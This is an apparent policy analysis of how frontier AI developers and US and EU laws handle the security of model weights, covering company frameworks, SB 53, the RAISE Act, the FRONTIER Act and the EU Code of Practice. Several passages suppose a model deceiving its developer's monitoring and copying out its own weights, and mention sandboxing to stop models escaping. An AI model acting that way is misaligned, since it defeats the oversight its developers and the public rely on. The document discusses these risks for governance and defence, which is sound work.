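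Google DeepMind's 2+ addresses the same two kinds of attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop, yet the company does not claim SL3. For weapons, its reason is that the people who would benefit most from the model couldn't carry out a theft on that scale. But a skilled gang could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a novice would then only need to download the file. Google DeepMind warns that a leak of such weights "could be highly damaging". For cyberattacks, it explains its trade-off more plainly than most frameworks do. It accepts that a well-resourced state might want the model, but declines to pay for the defences that might stop one.

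Google DeepMind requires many of its safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders, but it makes adequate weight security a condition of both further development and release. That is sensible, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

Google DeepMind's framework allows exceptions to all of these levels. A model counts as acceptable if its security reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The company might make that assessment because it protects the model at least as well as others protect similar ones, or because it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. So if every leading developer had SL2 security for a model that called for SL4, Google DeepMind could use SL2 too and still comply with its framework. Google DeepMind also describes the levels as the minimum that the whole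 field should apply, and says they will do little good unless everyone applies them.

According to a footnote, Google DeepMind aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles rather than with RAND's lists of measures. This is a fair reading of RAND, but it leaves out the lists, which are the part of the scale an outsider could most easily check item by item.

### OpenAI's halt

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, set two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needed security controls that met OpenAI's "High standard", which included layered defences, restricted access, checks on suppliers and independent audits. OpenAI did not tie the standard to a RAND level, and it focused more on the practices than on the attackers they should stop.

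OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models. It promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet one. This was the firmest consequence for falling short among the three companies, because it applied to development as well as release and did not depend on what competitors did. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing the standard, and no outsider had to agree that it was good enough.

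OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. All three companies therefore make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI sets itself the strictest conditions for lowering a requirement, and its public announcement would at least alert outsiders.

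### Five other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA made shorter promises about weights. The table describes their 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

| Developer | What triggers the promise | Promise about the weights | What follows if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A model that would significantly help with a catastrophic scenario, or uniquely enable one | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft; for the most dangerous models, as far as is feasible and commercially practical | No release; for the most dangerous models, Meta stops development |
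| Microsoft | A high or critical rating for a tracked capability | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; for critical ones, stronger measures still to be developed | Microsoft pauses development and deployment |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | Measures to prevent unauthorised access to weights and guardrails | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
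| xAI | None; the promise applies generally | Security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | None specified |
| NVIDIA | Frontier-level capabilities before deployment | Access for essential staff only, with rigorous security protocols | None specified for weights |

Microsoft's list of attackers closely resembles RAND's OC3 and includes the insiders that Anthropic left out in 2025. Microsoft's commitment is therefore the closest in the table to a promise of SL3, although the word "most" allows exceptions. xAI made a strong promise in a single sentence, without saying how it would keep the promise or what it would do if it failed. Meta's promise is hard to assess because the company would judge what is commercially practical when security was most expensive.

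### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Each score comes with a supporting quotation, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement. The criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process.

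Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The study counts weight security as part of treating risk, alongside safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. It calls this part containment, meaning information security controls that prevent theft of a model or its escape. The median for treating risk was 21 per cent, and the best practices combined would have reached 54 per cent. These figures cover all three kinds of measure, so they can't show whether a company's promises on weights were better or worse than its promises on misuse.

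The study's criteria for containment are more useful here than the totals. They require a developer to choose in advance a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its defences are strong enough, check that these measures keep working, and pause if it can't reach the required strength. Google DeepMind's table provides the sign of danger by matching a capability to a security level. But security can also be judged adequate on other grounds, which removes much of the measurable test of whether the defences are strong enough.

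Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards weaken together. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, without making clear who had the final say. Some had weakened commitments between editions without a clear justification. Anthropic at least keeps a changelog, so readers can look up its reasons, for example on its treatment of insiders, and disagree with them.

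The scores have limits, several of which the study acknowledges. Written commitments may not reflect what a company does, so a company with excellent security but a short document would score badly. The study checked whether commitments were present but did not rate their quality, and many of the scores required subjective judgement. SaferAI took its ideal from an earlier framework led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a company that disagreed with that ideal would lose marks for it. The study accepts that low scores may be natural in so young a field. The highest score belongs to a policy that Anthropic has replaced since the study came out in December 2025.

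### Which promises could a stranger test?

Suppose someone with no access to any of these companies wanted to know whether they were keeping their word on weight security.

The easiest promises to check concern documents and dates. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describe its security measures in it and log changes to its policy. Anyone can see whether the reports appear and when a Roadmap target moves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on weight security, placed among the measures that would block a misbehaving model. A company could meet all these deadlines with weak security, though, so meeting them shows only that it keeps the public informed.

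It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company has reached the thresholds that trigger its commitments. They can test a released model for dangerous abilities and argue that it has crossed a threshold, but they can't test a model that the company uses only internally, and models that automate AI research would first appear there. Google DeepMind may judge its AI research thresholds partly from its own progress in speeding up research, and only Google has that information. Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on evidence about how far competitors have got and how well they protect their models. Outsiders would struggle to establish either, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information itself.

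If a criminal gang stole xAI's weights and the theft became public, xAI would clearly have broken its promise to stop such attackers. A single theft would not show that a developer had broken a promise to stop "most" attackers, and years without a known theft would not show that either kind of promise had been kept.

Promises about what happens when security falls short are the hardest to test. Suppose Google DeepMind has a model that speeds up AI research enough to call for SL3, but protects it only at SL2+. The company may continue if it judges SL2+ adequate because its rivals do no better, and an outsider could not tell whether it had reached SL3. OpenAI's promise to halt was clearer. An outsider could detect a breach if the company rated a model Critical and released it without announcing any standard for such models, but not if it only continued training.

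Specific measures would be the simplest promises to verify for anyone allowed inside. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether two people must approve each request for the weights, or how many employees can read the file. Anthropic moved away from lists of specific measures in 2024 and again in 2026 because it found that they became too rigid as threats and methods changed. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals without the lists. Both companies had sensible engineering reasons, and publishing a full list would help attackers. But outsiders can check very little when a company promises only to reach a goal and is the sole judge of whether it has done so.

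## What must developers disclose under US law?

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, becoming the first American state to make large developers publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share most of its wording. All three laws penalise companies that break the promises in their own frameworks, which voluntary frameworks could not do.

California legislators presented the statute as a transparency measure and did not claim to be setting a security standard. A bill analysis from the California Legislature described "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. The statute's opening findings state an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires due care.

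### A duty to write a framework and follow it

SB 53's main duty falls on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), each company must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework.

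The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors, responding to incidents and managing the risks of using a model inside the company. Another, in section 22757.12(a)(7), is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

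That phrase covers both copying and tampering, whether by employees or outsiders. It does not cover distillation or the theft of training methods. It is unclear whether a model that copied its own weights would count as an "internal party", but a framework should address part of that problem anyway, because another of the ten subjects is the risk of a model evading its developer's oversight.

A developer can satisfy section 22757.12(a)(7) without naming an attacker, stating a security level, revealing how many people can copy the weights or giving more dangerous models stronger protection. Two of SB 53's other disclosure requirements don't set a minimum either. Developers must describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, but they do the reviewing themselves. They must also describe how they incorporate national standards,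 international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but SB 53 doesn't specify which ones, so a company could choose NIST's catalogue of controls, RAND's scale or something much less demanding.

SB 53 requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" the plans they publish. A developer that ignores its plan violates the law, and California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. In the restaurant example, a cook who posts 5 degrees and runs the fridge at 12 breaks the law, while one who posts 12 and runs it at 12 does not. SB 53 therefore combines a disclosure duty with a substantive duty that each company writes for itself.

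SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applies to a chief executive's interview as well as to the framework. But a company chooses what to put in its framework, so a developer that missed a goal in a separate document, such as Anthropic's Roadmap, would be harder to sue than one that missed a commitment in its framework.

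### What counts as unreleased?

SB 53 defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased". Under the word's ordinary meaning, a model's weights are still unreleased if the public uses the model only through a service.

A lawyer could argue that a model's weights count as released once the developer deploys the model, even if customers can only use it through a service. SB 53 requires a developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish a transparency report giving its "release date", so deployment releases the model and perhaps its weights too. The argument is weak, because section 22757.12(a)(7) concerns unreleased weights, not unreleased models, and SB 53 instructs courts to interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes. It would also let a developer stop describing how it protects the weights on launch day, when more people start trying to steal them.

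SB 53 does not settle whether weights are still unreleased after a developer gives them to a cloud company that hosts the model or to a few chosen researchers. It also leaves unclear whether the framework has to describe how the recipient protects its copy. This gap matters because both leaks that RAND counted in 2024 involved models that the developer had already shared with selected outsiders.

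### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It doesn't have to publish the review's findings or even disclose that the review took place.

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. It also doesn't define "material", so the developer initially decides whether a change must be published. The developer can publish after the change has taken effect, and SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds it in the meantime.

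On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after the release, to publish the change and its reasons. It might also have argued that it didn't have to disclose the change, which it regarded as minor. Anthropic recorded the change in its public changelog, so in this case the law would have required little more than the company did anyway.

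The rule should matter more to a company that would prefer to drop a promise quietly, because it would have to put its reasons in writing, and journalists and rivals could criticize them.

### Developers A and B

The effect of the duty to comply depends on what a developer has written. For example, two imaginary companies could have identical security, with 300 employees at each able to copy the weights and nobody monitoring the copying.

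Developer A says in its framework, "Our security should probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee from stealing our weights." Developer B promises in its framework to "protect unreleased weights with industry-standard controls".

| What happens | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general learns about the 300 employees and the missing monitoring | Strong evidence that A is not following its framework, since little would stop a dishonest employee | B can reply that its rivals have the same weaknesses |
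| An employee steals the weights | Further evidence against A, though not proof, because A promised only that a thief would "probably" fail | The theft alone doesn't show that B's controls were below the industry's standard |
| The company gives up defending against insiders | A must publish a new framework, with reasons, within 30 days | B doesn't have to change a word |

B's reply would be a good one. In 2024, RAND listed cutting the number of people with access to the weights among the measures that frontier developers had not fully put in place. To prove that B fell short, the attorney general would need to know what other developers do, and most of that is secret.

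A faces more legal risk than B, even though their weights are equally easy to steal. If A reduced the number of people with access to its weights to 20 and began monitoring them, while B did nothing, A's weights would be much safer. But A would still be more likely to be sued, because it would still be the one with a testable promise. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise A to replace that promise with wording like B's.

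Two possible objections limit this reward for vagueness. The attorney general could argue that "industry-standard controls" fails SB 53's requirement that a developer describe its practices, because the phrase names none. The state could also object that B has to explain which best practices it incorporates. But B could easily meet both objections by adding that it encrypts the weights, requires multi-factor login and limits access to staff who need it. All of these are SL1 measures, and B could maintain that all 300 employees "need" access.

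The penalty is also small, capped by SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The fine alone should not push A to be vague, though bad publicity from a state lawsuit might. A company may also want to be specific to win customers or recruit security staff, and Google DeepMind named RAND levels in its framework before any law required it to publish one. B's promise could become stricter if the rest of the industry improved. Still, SB 53 gives companies a reason to write less, because it holds them to whatever they write and does not reward them for writing more.

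### When must a developer report a theft?

Frontier developers of any size must report each "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The first of the definition's four parts covers accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a thief copies a developer's complete weights file in March and the developer finds out in April. It owes the state no report because nobody has been hurt. If somebody uses the stolen model in September to make a toxin and three people fall ill, the developer must report the theft within 15 days of discovering the incident, which may mean first tracing the illnesses back to its model. Had it reported the theft in April, investigators could have spent the summer looking for the copy.

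SB 53 sets a 24-hour disclosure deadline for a critical safety incident that "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this doesn't help with a dangerous theft of weights, because under the first part of the definition a theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt.

The other parts of the definition close some of this gap. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk can come from storing a model as well as from using it, so a disaster that followed a theft could count even if the damage was purely financial. But the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without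 meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a stolen model step by step through a billion-dollar cyberattack and nobody was injured, the attack would probably fall outside the definition.

The reporting rule also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This part excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it doesn't require injury. So if no one was injured, a developer might still have to report within 15 days that a model had tricked the monitoring system and copied out its own weights, but it wouldn't have to report an employee who carried out the same file on a hard drive.

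Some threshold makes sense, because without one a developer would have to report every time an engineer opened a folder without permission, and the office would receive too many trivial notices. That justifies excluding mere access, but not waiting for an injury before reporting that someone has copied the whole file. Early warning is more valuable here than for most kinds of breach because nobody can retrieve stolen weights.

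The injury condition also limits what the public will learn. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Developers need not tell the office about a theft with no known victims, so a report that listed no thefts would not show that none had occurred.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more widely in its whistleblower protections, where a theft also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". The wider definition doesn't extend the duty to report, but it helps determine which employees the law protects. Those are the employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include people who guard weights. They may tell the attorney general if their employer breaks SB 53, including by breaking the employer's own framework. Whether they can show a breach depends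 partly on how the framework is worded. An engineer at Developer A who notices the 300 employees can report a broken promise, while one at Developer B would first have to show what the industry's standard is.

### New York and Illinois

The three state laws follow "the same core regulatory template", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Their clauses on weight security are identical, including the undefined word "unreleased", but the surrounding text differs.

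New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed subjects, whereas California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company can have an approach to something it has barely started on, but "handles" suggests what it does now. "In detail" is the more useful addition. Developer B's single phrase about industry-standard controls would be hard to defend as a detailed description, and its three basic measures might be too. But a company could comply by describing weak security in detail, so the New York law requires fuller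 disclosure without requiring stronger protection.

New York also let an office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more. The office could ask how many people can copy the weights, or which attackers a developer plans for. California gave its agencies much less authority. Its Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but this review does not include the terms "unreleased" and "critical safety incident".

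New York, like California, now requires developers to report stolen weights only once someone has been hurt. Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act listed unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident, with no mention of injury in that item, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amendment repealed the old article and adopted California's definition. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's, 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

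Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the word "approaches" from California's law but omits "in detail". Its main new requirement is a yearly outside audit, meant to test whether a developer has done what the law and the developer's own framework require. An auditor of Developer B would therefore check for "industry-standard controls" based on the auditor's own interpretation of that phrase.

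| | Framework duty starts | How a developer must describe weight security | When it must report a weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Already in force | "Describes how" it "approaches" its practices | After death or injury, within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | "Describes in detail how" it "handles" its practices | After death or injury, within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | "Describes how" it "approaches" its practices | After death or injury, within 72 hours |

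A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework to satisfy the strictest wording. From January 2027, that will be New York's "in detail", although the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Such a law could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

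The White House has tried to restrain state AI laws without a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the argument of EPIC, a privacy group, that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

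But political pressure can work without legal force. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It borrows much of California's text but is stronger on weights in several places. The bill would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any unauthorised change or copying of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt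 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The March theft would count as an incident as soon as the thief had the file. The definition is probably too broad, since it would also cover an engineer who opened a folder of weights by mistake.

The bill also covers "nonpublic" weights, a clearer term than "unreleased" for a model that customers use through a service. It defines a material modification as a significant change to a framework, including a change in how the developer mitigates catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had difficulty describing its decision to leave out many insiders as minor under that definition.

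The FRONTIER Act would depart most from the state laws by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks, which would have to address weight security. These requirements could oblige every company to name the attackers it aims to defend against. It is uncertain whether they could also fix a level of protection. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests rules about what a framework contains more than about how good the security must be.

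In exchange, the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53, though it is arguable whether a bar on "new" obligations would reach existing laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one harmonised national approach.

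Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken the rules on weight security. If the FRONTIER Act replaced California's definition of an incident with its own, developers would have to treat many more thefts as incidents. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. That test might preserve New York's "in detail" requirement and override its injury condition if applied clause by clause, but the result could differ if it were applied to each law as a whole. It is unclear who would decide.

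According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the start of December, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. She may go ahead without him in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Until Congress acts, none of the three state frontier AI laws requires a developer whose weights are stolen in the United States to tell the authorities if nobody has been hurt and the theft fits no other part of the laws' definitions.

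## What does the EU require beyond a description?

A developer with weak security can comply with California's law by describing that security accurately. In the European Union the same developer could be breaking the law, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify what level is adequate, but regulators can overrule a developer's judgment that its security is good enough.

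### What counts as adequate?

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models that can perform many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models. The Act has no revenue test like California's $500 million one, so a small company that trains a large model has the same duty as Google.

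artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* does not define "adequate". The Act comes closest to a definition in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, developers should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft, and can protect a model by securing its weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Protection should also be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", so a model that could help someone build a weapon may need stronger security than an ordinary chatbot. The recital does not specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

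SB 53 leaves a developer to review the adequacy of its own safeguards, but under the AI Act the Commission can form its own view of whether they are adequate. A developer can't avoid that by publishing a less demanding framework.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

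It is less clear whether the duty protects a model that a company uses only in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this could exclude an unreleased model that speeds up a laboratory's own research, which may be the most valuable model to steal. Recital 115 suggests otherwise, because it refers to protection along "the entire model lifecycle". SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

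### A voluntary route to compliance

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is available. Thirteen independent experts drew up the current code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it in July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, deals with weights. The Commission confirmed in an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the code met the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

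Following the Code makes compliance easier to show, but the Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55, regulators presume that a developer complies only if it meets a harmonised standard, so CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to be mistaken in describing signatories as gaining a "presumption of conformity". Signing does make enforcement more predictable, because the European Commission undertook in its *General FAQ* (2025) to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

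### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the Code covers security. One of its measures, Measure 6.1, requires a signatory to write a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its security is "intended to protect against".

The signatory writes the goal, but the goal must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors". The glossary defines the first two. Its definition of non-state external threats matches RAND's description of a crime syndicate at OC3, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. Insiders include senior managers, researchers, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company and models that copy out their own weights. The definition of insider threats also covers accidental leaks.

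Every Security Goal must therefore cover the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The Code still does not require SL3, because it does not specify how likely a signatory's measures must be to succeed. An SL3 system should probably stop such attackers, whereas the Code requires a signatory to take "appropriate" measures to meet its goal. One company might think that means stopping nine in ten attackers, and another might think it means six in ten.

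The minimum would have ruled out some earlier promises. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as narrowed in May 2025, could not have served as a Security Goal because the Code's definition of insiders expressly includes senior researchers. The imaginary Developer B would have to rewrite its promise of "industry-standard controls", which names no attacker. Developer A, which promised to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, would only need to add a few attackers, such as the model itself.

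The main uncertainty is whether companies must defend against states. The Code covers states only as "other expected threat actors", and each signatory decides which attackers to expect, considering its models' current and likely future capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework acknowledges that a well-resourced state might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but recommends only Level 2+ security for it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, could ask why Google doesn't expect an attack from a state that wants the model. Google could answer that a state might want the model without trying to steal it. The Code doesn't settle this, though a company whose model could automate AI research would struggle to argue that no state would try to steal it.

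The Code also ties security to whether a company may proceed with a model. Signatories must keep the risk from theft "acceptable", and may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but under Commitment 4 these must normally include measurable grades of capability and leave a margin for safeguards that fail. Its framework must also outline the security that each grade would require. On paper this resembles OpenAI's promise to halt, extended to every signatory, and it has the same weakness, because each company does its own assessment. But nothing in the chapter lets a signatory lower its safeguards because a competitor's are worse, whereas Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks allow this in some circumstances.

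### Which models are exempt?

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

The test is hard to apply when a model is inferior in some respects but not others. Suppose a developer's model is worse than the open-weight Kimi K3 at programming and general knowledge but better at designing proteins. If "inferior" means inferior on average, the developer can leave the weights unprotected, even though the model's one advantage is in biology, where theft could do the most damage. The better reading is that the model must be inferior in every respect that matters for severe risks. Samwald and colleagues indirectly support this reading, since signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing those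 risks.

The exemption will also grow over time. As stronger open models come out, more closed models will become exempt from the commitment, including some that developers still sell. The Code will then no longer require developers to protect those models against tampering or theft, even though a sabotaged model can harm its customers whether or not an open rival exists. Article 55 has no such exemption, so developers would still have to protect these models adequately, although they could argue that a model nobody needs to steal requires very little protection.

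For the models it covers, the Code requires protection until the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them, so the requirement still applies after a model launches as an online service. SB 53 leaves open how long protection must last.

### The measures in Appendix 4

Under Measure 6.2, signatories must take appropriate measures to meet the Security Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one method of achieving each objective. A signatory may replace a listed method with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it can't drop the objective.

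The first group covers the company's general network. Most of its measures are routine, such as multi-factor login, strong passwords, filters for suspicious email, a policy on removable drives and regular software updates. Two are more demanding. Devices must identify themselves using the 802.1x protocol before joining the network, and the network must follow "zero trust" principles, so that being inside it doesn't give anyone automatic access.

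The second group protects the weights themselves:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy.
- Devices that hold copies raise an alert if someone copies weights to a machine the company doesn't manage.
- Encryption protects stored and travelling copies "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security. A thief who tried every possible key would face about 10^77 of them, so the sensible target is the key itself, which the company must keep on a dedicated security chip.
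- The company decrypts weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
- The company uses confidential computing, again "as appropriate".
- Only staff who need to be there may enter the data centres, and the company regularly inspects for intruders and unauthorised devices.

The third group covers the software that people and programs use to reach the weights. The company must explicitly authorise each person and program and check the list at least every six months. It must review the software for flaws and make copying harder, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave. It must also limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, but the Code gives no figure. The imaginary company with 300 readers could cut the number to 250 and claim to have set a limit, but on the same invented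 odds its yearly risk would fall only from 26 per cent to about 22. The AI Office's better objection would be that a company with 250 such readers is not meeting a goal that includes protecting the weights from insiders.

The fourth group is about insiders. Anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights must pass a background check, and staff must learn to recognise and report insider threats. To stop models from escaping, the company runs them in sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the system. It also checks training data for signs of tampering.

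The last group is meant to show that the rest works. It includes simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, periodic integrity tests of staff and a security team that responds to alerts. Outside experts review the company's security only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only "as appropriate". The company presumably judges first whether its own expertise is adequate, and companies with the weakest teams may be the least able to recognize that theirs is not.

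### Which RAND level does the list resemble?

The comparison below sets some of the Code's measures beside the level at which they first appear in RAND's benchmarks.

| Measure | In the Code | In RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking every copy of the weights | Required | SL2 |
| Security reviews by outsiders | If internal expertise is inadequate, and as appropriate | SL2, mandatory |
| 802.1x network login | Required | SL3 |
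| Fewer people with direct access to weights | Required, without a number | SL3 |
| Approval of sensitive actions by more than one person | Not listed | SL3 |
| Two independent layers of security | Not listed | SL3 |
| Attack tests by an elite outside team | Frequent tests as appropriate, by no particular team | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | As appropriate | SL4, when available |
| Integrity tests of staff | Periodic | SL4, occasional |

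The list roughly matches RAND's SL2, plus a good part of SL3 and a couple of measures from SL4. It falls short of SL2 on outside reviews, and it leaves out the second layer of security that RAND expects at SL3. The comparison is rough because some measures, such as zero trust, appear at several RAND levels with increasing strictness.

The listed measures are therefore weaker than the Security Goal requires. A signatory that took only those measures would probably not stop ten skilled criminals with €1 million, let alone a dishonest engineer. The list follows the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum, so a signatory must add whatever else its Security Goal needs. It must also be able to explain why its measures are enough.

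Signatories may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so a company could begin a training run with modest protection. This works better for measures a company can switch on quickly than for hardware. The European Commission also accepted in 2025 that signatories might need time to implement Commitment 6 in particular. It promised to treat those that had not finished as acting in good faith, and set no deadline for finishing.

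### What the AI Office learns

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires them to state their Security Goal, describe all the security measures they have taken, explain how these meet the goal, and justify any alternative to a listed method. The explanation must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example.

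Developer B's three basic measures might satisfy California's requirements, but they would make a poor Model Report. B would have to list insiders as potential attackers and then explain how encryption, multi-factor login and a need-to-know rule stop the 300 people whom all three let through. A reader could probably see that the explanation was inadequate without inspecting B's servers. But a company could still exaggerate how well its measures work.

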